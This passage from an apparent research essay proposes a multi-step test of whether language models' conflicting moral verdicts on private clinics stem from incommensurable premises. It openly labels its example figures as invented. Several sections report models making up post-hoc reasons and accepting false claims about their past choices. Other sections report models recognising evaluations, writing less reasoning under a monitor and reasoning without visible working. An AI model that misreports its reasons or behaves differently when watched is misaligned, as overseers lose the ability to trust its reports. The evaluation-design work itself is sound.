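Written hierarchies do the same thing more permanently. Tang and colleagues represent them as simple paths in a priority graph. One path puts the developer's system message above the user's requests, and those above retrieved documents. This path ranks sources of instructions, so it determines whose instructions take priority. If none of these sources mentions private medicine, the ranking doesn't help a model choose between equality and liberty. Another of their examples ranks justice above sustainability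 and sustainability above economic value. That doesn't help either, because both sides of the dispute claim that justice supports them. Settling the dispute would take a more specific rule, such as "where equal access and freedom of contract conflict, equal access prevails".

There is a good case for calling such a rule a shared standard, because it applies to every user, can be published in advance, and stops the model from giving opposite verdicts on the same case. People who disagree deeply about ethics often accept a common procedure. Doctors with different moral views can follow one triage protocol, each for their own reasons, because patients would fare worse if each doctor improvised. Users might likewise accept a developer's rule because they value predictability, whichever premise it favours.

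The case against is that a shared standard can't presuppose one of the premises it ranks, but "equal access prevails" does. A defender of liberty can propose the opposite rule, and the two rules then conflict in the same way the original premises did. The trials with power support the same objection. If a ranking counted as a standard whenever it could govern a model's choices, "power comes first" would count too. Adding the instruction changed the answers, as adding any other premise does.

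In practice the answer depends on why people accept the rule. If both sides accept the procedure that produced it, for reasons that don't favour either side, they share a standard for what the model should do. The defender of liberty can still think the rule is mistaken, just as a doctor can follow a protocol she thinks is wrong. A rule that a developer writes alone, or that training instils without anyone noticing, doesn't come from a procedure that both sides accept.

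Gemma 4 has a single ordering of whom to sacrifice on the Moral Machine, which would settle nearly every such case the same way each time. This consistency would help people who would rather save the doctor than the child predict Gemma 4's choices, but it would give them no new reason to agree with those choices.

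## How a test for incommensurable premises would work

A model without one stable ranking may be moving between premises that no shared standard ranks, or it may simply be unreliable. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to examine the reasons as well as the verdicts, and then change the reasons to see what happens. Researchers have tried several of the necessary steps separately, but nobody seems to have combined them, so the full test is only a proposal:

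1. Ask the same moral question many times and measure how often the verdict changes.
2. Extract the premises from each answer and check that the verdict follows from them.
3. Work out how well the premises predict the verdicts.
4. Supply a premise, or remove one, and see whether the verdict changes with it.
5. Ask the model for *adjudication*, which means deciding which of the rival premises should prevail, as distinct from judging the case itself.
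6. Improve one option slightly and see whether the split in the verdicts moves.
7. Check whether words such as "right" support the same inferences under both sets of premises.
8. Repeat the test on factual questions, where a shared standard exists.

Suppose the question is whether a state may let private clinics operate. The liberty premises imply that it may, and the equality premises imply that it may not. Asking whether the state may abolish private medicine would reverse these verdicts. The results for this example are invented.

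### Repeating the question and extracting the premises

An evaluator asks the question 200 times in the same words. The model permits the clinics in 110 answers and forbids them in 90, so two answers picked at random conflict about half the time. A noise floor that high would make the case useless in a rewording test, because no rewording could raise the conflict rate much further. In this test, the evaluator tries to explain the conflict, since the random draw of an early token may have selected the premises each answer uses.

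The prompt's wording has to stay fixed at this stage. If it varied, a version about a doctor opening a clinic might make both the liberty premises and the verdict "permissible" more common, and the two would then occur together even if neither led to the other. Later rounds can vary the wording, the order of the options and their labels, as Chawla and colleagues did. The instructions that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their rewriting model for its persuasive versions would work here, because they allow changes to the narrator's framing but not to any event, action or outcome.

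A second model then lists the premises in each answer. It should receive the reasons but not the verdict, because otherwise it may invent premises to fit the verdict. People should check a sample of its lists, because scoring models can disagree badly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two models from the same family judge whether the same replies accepted the user's framing. The smaller model classified 5.2 per cent of the replies as accepting it, and the larger model classified 54.3 per cent that way.

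### Checking the logic with a solver

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also provide a way to check that two duties really conflict. They had a model translate each dilemma from their four novels into a statement of the facts and two duties. A logic solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true, then applied three criteria:

- The facts and the first duty can hold together.
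- The facts and the second duty can hold together.
- The facts and both duties cannot all hold together.

Of 185 candidates, 156 met all three. In the clinics case, the equality duty requires the state to close the clinics (C), and the liberty duty requires it not to forbid agreements between doctors and patients (not-F). If the state closes the clinics, it forbids those agreements (if C, then F), so it can meet either duty alone but not both.

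The result depends on the translation. If the translator omits the fact that closing the clinics means forbidding the agreements, the solver finds a world where the state closes every clinic and forbids nothing, so the test rejects a real conflict. Something like this may have happened in a batch of 130 dilemmas that a model wrote from scratch. The solver found that someone could fulfil both duties in 20 of them, and seven of those 20 contained no facts. In eight others, one duty was impossible by itself, mostly because the stated facts ruled it out.

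The criteria establish that each side is consistent and that the two sides conflict, but not that a verdict follows from its premises. The evaluator has to use the solver to check whether the premises could be true while the verdict is false. The evaluator must also reject any premise that restates the verdict or states that the verdict follows from the other reasons, since either kind would make every answer valid.

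Some answers would fail this check. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that had chosen to save the smaller of two groups of people. When nothing in the prompt pushed the models towards that choice, 11.4 per cent of the answers gave saving more lives as the main reason, even though that reason supports saving the larger group.

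De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their translation treats every duty as absolute, so it cannot express that one duty outweighs another. They suggest adding weights, but until someone does, the evaluator should set aside any answer that weighs equality against liberty and have a person read it, because it may contain the standard the test is meant to find.

### How well the premises predict the verdicts

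Suppose 100 of the 200 answers rest on liberty and 100 on equality. The evaluator can measure how uncertain the verdict is in each group with the entropy formula Scherrer and colleagues used, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. It gives 1 bit for an even split between two verdicts and 0 for unanimous answers.

| | Permit | Forbid | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 answers | 110 | 90 | 0.99 bits |
| 100 liberty-based answers | 96 | 4 | 0.24 bits |
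| 100 equality-based answers | 14 | 86 | 0.58 bits |

Someone who doesn't know an answer's premises faces 0.99 bits of uncertainty about its verdict. Someone who does know them faces 0.41 on average, which is midway between 0.24 and 0.58. The premises therefore remove about 0.58 of the 0.99 bits. (It is a coincidence that the equality group's own uncertainty is also 0.58.)

If 56 of the liberty-based answers and 54 of the equality-based ones had permitted the clinics, the total permitting them would still be 110, but knowing the premise would remove only 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. In a sample this size, premises unrelated to the verdicts would appear to remove about 0.004 bits on average by chance.

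In the same figures, two liberty-based answers conflict about 8 per cent of the time and two equality-based answers about 24 per cent, but a liberty-based answer and an equality-based answer conflict 83 per cent of the time. Most of the noise floor in this example therefore comes from changes of premises. The evaluator should still read the 14 equality-based answers that permit the clinics. Some may reflect a factual disagreement about whether the clinics give anyone an advantage, and the rest probably contain a mistake.

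The formula is standard, but apparently no one has used it on premises extracted from moral answers. It also can't show whether the premises or the verdict came first.

### Supplying and removing premises

To find out whether the premises affect the verdict, the evaluator has to change them. A prompt in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) could help the evaluator write the new premises. The model receives a moral value and a scenario and has to derive, step by step, a general precept that mentions none of the people involved. From "equal access" it might derive "no institution may sell important benefits that some people cannot get".

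Suppose the model permits the clinics in 95 of 100 answers when the prompt supplies the liberty premises, and in 12 of 100 when it supplies the equality premises. MacIntyre's diagnosis predicts this result, but a model that simply gives whichever verdict its prompt favors would also produce it.

Removing a premise is harder. The evaluator could stop the model halfway through a liberty-based answer, delete the sentence about freedom of contract and let the model finish. If 94 of 100 such answers still permit the clinics, the deleted sentence probably had little effect on the verdict, but if only about 55 do, it mattered. Some answers will restate the premise in other words, and the evaluator has to count those separately.

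The reverse operation is to insert reasoning that the model didn't write. The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) does this to test whether stated reasoning is faithful. A grader identifies the main claim of the inserted reasoning and of each part of the model's response, then assigns each claim one stance from a fixed list. Parts that reach no clear conclusion get "I don't know". An evaluator could use the same procedure with "permit", "forbid" and "no verdict" as the stances. But some of *RFEval*'s stances depend on an answer key, and there is no answer key for conflicts between equality and liberty.

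### Asking which premise should prevail

The adjudication step asks the model about the premises directly. In a neutral version, the prompt sets out both arguments, in random order, and asks whether there is a reason to prefer one premise that doesn't already assume it. In two further versions, the model first receives one side's premises as background. The results might look like this:

| Background | Equality should prevail | Liberty should prevail | Undecided |
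|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 39 | 20 |
| Equality premises | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| Liberty premises | 6 | 87 | 7 |

This model's adjudication follows whichever premise the prompt supplied. A model with one stable ranking would favour the same premise in all three rows.

The reasons matter more than the totals. The model might propose choosing the premise under which fewer people die of treatable illness. The evaluator would then give the model the equality premises as background and ask whether someone who holds them could accept this test, then repeat the question with the liberty premises. A defender of liberty could object that the test lets a count of deaths override people's agreements, which is the point in dispute. A proposal that seemed acceptable from both sides would be a candidate for a shared standard, and people who hold each view should then judge it themselves. Nobody seems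 to have tried this with language models.

### Improving an option and checking the words

Suppose the law also required every private clinic to treat one public patient a year for free. If the model had been using a single exact scale, with permitting and forbidding the clinics tied, this small improvement would break the tie, and every answer should be to permit them. If the premises are incommensurable, the share of answers on each side should hardly change, because the strict equality premises still rule the clinics out and the liberty premises already allowed them.

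This step tests an assumption that some researchers build into their methods. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model as indifferent between two options when it gives each a probability of one half, provided it has no bias towards the option listed first. The study's axioms allow for indifference but not for a failure to rank the options.

The result is hard to interpret because a noisy single ranking would also shift only a little. On the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement worth 0.1 points would raise permissions from 55 to about 57.5 per cent, and the evaluator would need about 6,000 answers to each version to detect the change reliably. A series of larger improvements would be more practical, such as ten free patients, then a hundred, then a thousand. On a noisy scale, permissions should rise gradually in both groups of answers. If the equality premises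 are strict, answers in the equality group should remain refusals until the premises no longer apply because the clinics exclude almost nobody. Wang argues that choices alone cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones, so the evaluator must also check whether the reasons change.

The test for moral words starts from MacIntyre's claim that the rival premises use different concepts. The evaluator asks the model to accept that patients have a right to treatment, and then asks what follows:

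- Does someone have a duty to provide the treatment?
- May the state tax people to pay for it?
- Does a doctor who turns a patient away wrong that patient?

Given the equality premises, the model might answer yes to all three questions. Given the liberty premises, it might answer no to all three and explain that the right only stops other people from interfering. One answer could then assert a right to treatment and another deny it without contradiction, because they would be using "right" in different senses.

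The evaluator should run the same check on "permissible". If that word supports different inferences on the two sides, the verdicts themselves may not conflict. Repeating the check on an ordinary word such as "hospital", which should support the same inferences on both sides, would show how much the answers vary by chance. No one appears to have tried this step either. Its results would need careful interpretation, since Davidson saw no general principle for telling a difference of concept from a difference of opinion.

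### Factual questions as a control

Factual questions show what the results look like when a shared standard exists. The evaluator might ask whether hospital patients waited longer last year than the year before. One answer relies on patients' memories, and another on the hospital's admission records. The evaluator supplies each source in turn and asks the model which should prevail. A competent model should choose the records every time, for a reason that even someone relying on memory could accept, such as people's tendency to misremember dates.

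If the model instead favours whichever source the prompt supplied, it will probably do the same with equality and liberty, and we will learn little about morality from the moral results. Chawla and colleagues showed that such controls matter when they found that several of their models seemed to have more than one ordering of cities or isotopes.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Contradiction from shared premises | Incommensurable premises | One stable ranking | Noise |
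|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | Answers with the same premises conflict | Answers conflict mainly when their premises differ | Answers rarely conflict | Answers conflict whatever their premises |
| Validity | At least one of two opposed verdicts doesn't follow | Both verdicts follow | The verdict follows | No pattern |
| Uncertainty the premises remove | Little | Most of it | Little, as there is little to remove | Almost none |
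| Supplying a premise | Verdicts still conflict | The verdict follows the premise | The verdict stays the same unless the prompt says to assume the premise | No steady effect |
| Adjudication | No clear prediction | Follows the supplied premise | The same premise always prevails | Varies, whatever the prompt supplies |
| Small improvement | No clear prediction | The split hardly moves | A close case may tip | The split hardly moves |
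| Moral words | Same inferences | Inferences may differ | Same inferences | No pattern |
| Factual questions | Similar mistakes are likely | A shared standard prevails | A shared standard prevails | Similar variation is likely |

Two unqualified verdicts of "permissible" and "impermissible" on the same case contradict each other whichever column applies, provided "permissible" has the same sense in both. The columns then differ in how the conflict arose. A real model will probably show a mixture. The 200 answers above fit incommensurable premises best, but the 14 unexpected permissions may belong under contradiction or noise.

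Most of the table's entries for incommensurable premises would also fit a model that merely adopts whatever its prompt contains. The factual questions are the main exception.

### Reasons the model makes up

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The model had not made a choice at that point, since every run had the same transcript and so left the model in the same state. Once random sampling had produced a choice, the model gave explanations that fit it. In a control, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, and the model gave that reason. So a model can report a reason that is already in its context, but if there was none, it will readily supply one afterwards. A model's answer when asked why it permitted the clinics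 is therefore weak evidence of its premises unless they appeared in the transcript before the verdict.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, went further and told models that they had made the opposite choice. Fifteen models compared two pieces of text and explained their preference. Wu then calmly credited each with preferring the other text and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. When the first reply had contained only a label and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. (People did worse in a similar task, where they missed 91 per cent of the switches.)

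An evaluator could adapt this by taking a model that had forbidden the clinics and telling it that it had permitted them. If the model then defends the clinics by appealing to freedom of contract, its premises depend on the verdict it was told it gave, and the 0.58 bits may reflect only that dependence.

The decisive premise may also never appear in the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A three-premise argument about clinics takes much less working than those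 problems, so a model could easily work through one set of premises and write down another.

### Deference to the prompt

When a model's verdicts follow a supplied premise, the model may be reasoning from the premise or just obeying it. An absurd premise can help the evaluator tell which. The evaluator might supply the principle that a state may allow only businesses whose names begin with a vowel, and add that none of the clinics' names do. If the equality premises cut permissions from 55 to 12 per cent and the vowel principle cuts them to 15 per cent, the model is treating the two alike.

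The control works only if the prompt presents the principle as somebody's opinion. If the evaluator tells the model to assume the principle is true, forbidding the clinics is the right answer, and the result shows only that the model can draw a valid inference. The evaluator should also ask the model to choose between the vowel principle and the liberty premises. If the model can explain why the vowel principle is worse, it has some standard for ranking premises, and it is then more interesting if the model finds no standard for ranking equality and liberty.

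Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, used a different control. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favoured one answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when the endorsement was helpful and abandoned 32 per cent of their right answers when it was misleading. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent.

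Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions, but the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The division between helpful and harmful endorsements was therefore close to arbitrary, so the equal rates for the two aren't surprising. The study is more useful as evidence that a bare endorsement, with no moral premise in it, changes many verdicts. A supplied premise should have to change more verdicts than a bare endorsement does before anyone credits its content.

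Instructions may not remove the problem. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions made them follow both kinds of endorsement less, but asking them to reason first made them follow both more. Training can make the problem worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their more decisive model also accepted users' framing more often. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the premise that is easiest to obtain, which is the one in the prompt.

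### Hedged answers

Many answers will not give a plain verdict. An evaluator who starts with 250 answers and discards 50 hedged ones may get a clean table of 200, but the 50 could include the answers in which the model noticed that the premises conflict. It would be better to sort every answer into one of five groups:

- permits the clinics;
- forbids them;
- makes the verdict depend on facts;
- makes it depend on moral premises;
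- declines to answer.

The fourth group is the closest a model comes to disclosing the conflict, and its size is a result in itself.

Training affects how often models hedge. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect preference data by making people choose between two alternatives, with no way to say that they cannot compare them. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model, the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent. Nothing suggests that the model had become more direct because it had found a standard for comparing the options.

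Inviting the model to say that it can't decide carries the opposite risk, that it will say so even when the premises can be ranked. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B sometimes declared two items unranked after an incomplete search, although the comparisons in the prompt ranked them. The evaluator should therefore include some pairs of premises with an obvious ranking, such as liberty and the vowel principle, and count how often the model says it can't decide between them.

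### Ethical frameworks in place of traditions

The test should extract the model's premises rather than just ask it to answer as a utilitarian and then as a Kantian. MacIntyre's traditions include standards for judging arguments, which a framework label doesn't supply. This also applies to the labels in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, which sorts reasoning by framework, although it cites MacIntyre in its definition of virtue ethics.

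Assigning a moral framework to a language model may change little about how it argues. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue from five assigned frameworks, and 86 per cent of the stylistic features they measured shifted in the same direction under all five. Words typical of Kant's ethics even became rarer in answers to the Kantian prompts. These results concern only style, but they suggest that the model argued in one manner with five sets of vocabulary. A test based on such prompts could therefore show that premises conflict within a model's answers, but not that two moral traditions conflict.

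### Models that recognise the test

A question about private clinics, repeated 200 times and followed by a request to rank equality against liberty, looks like a test. A model that recognises it as one may give a more balanced answer than it would give a health minister. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching, which would leave fewer premises to extract.

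A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post. Anthropic had reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness appeared to shape a real choice. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Anthropic's figure does not come from questions like the one about the clinics, so the size of the effect on those questions is unknown.

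One remedy is to place the question within an ordinary task, such as drafting a briefing for a minister. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in the standard tool on which the simulation was based. An evaluator could also compare verdicts from runs where the model mentions a test with those from runs where it doesn't, though this comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

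### When the model finds no standard

Even a test that avoids all these problems can miss a standard that exists. If 60 separate attempts to adjudicate produce no reason that both sides could accept, the chance of finding one on any single attempt could still be as high as 5 per cent. Adding more models is of limited help, because they have learned from much the same writing and may all miss the same argument.

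A single success would be more informative than many failures, because finding one reason for preferring equality or liberty that defenders of both could accept would show that the two premises are not incommensurable. A model that only picks a side has not found such a reason. Wang notes that people often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a new preference. Someone who comes to prefer equality this way may have no reason to offer that a person who came to prefer liberty could accept.

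A model may also find no standard because no one has written one down yet. MacIntyre allows that a reason to prefer one tradition to its rival may appear only much later. Physicists asked in 1650 to rank their rival theories of motion might have had no agreed standard either, decades before Newton published his *Principia* in 1687.
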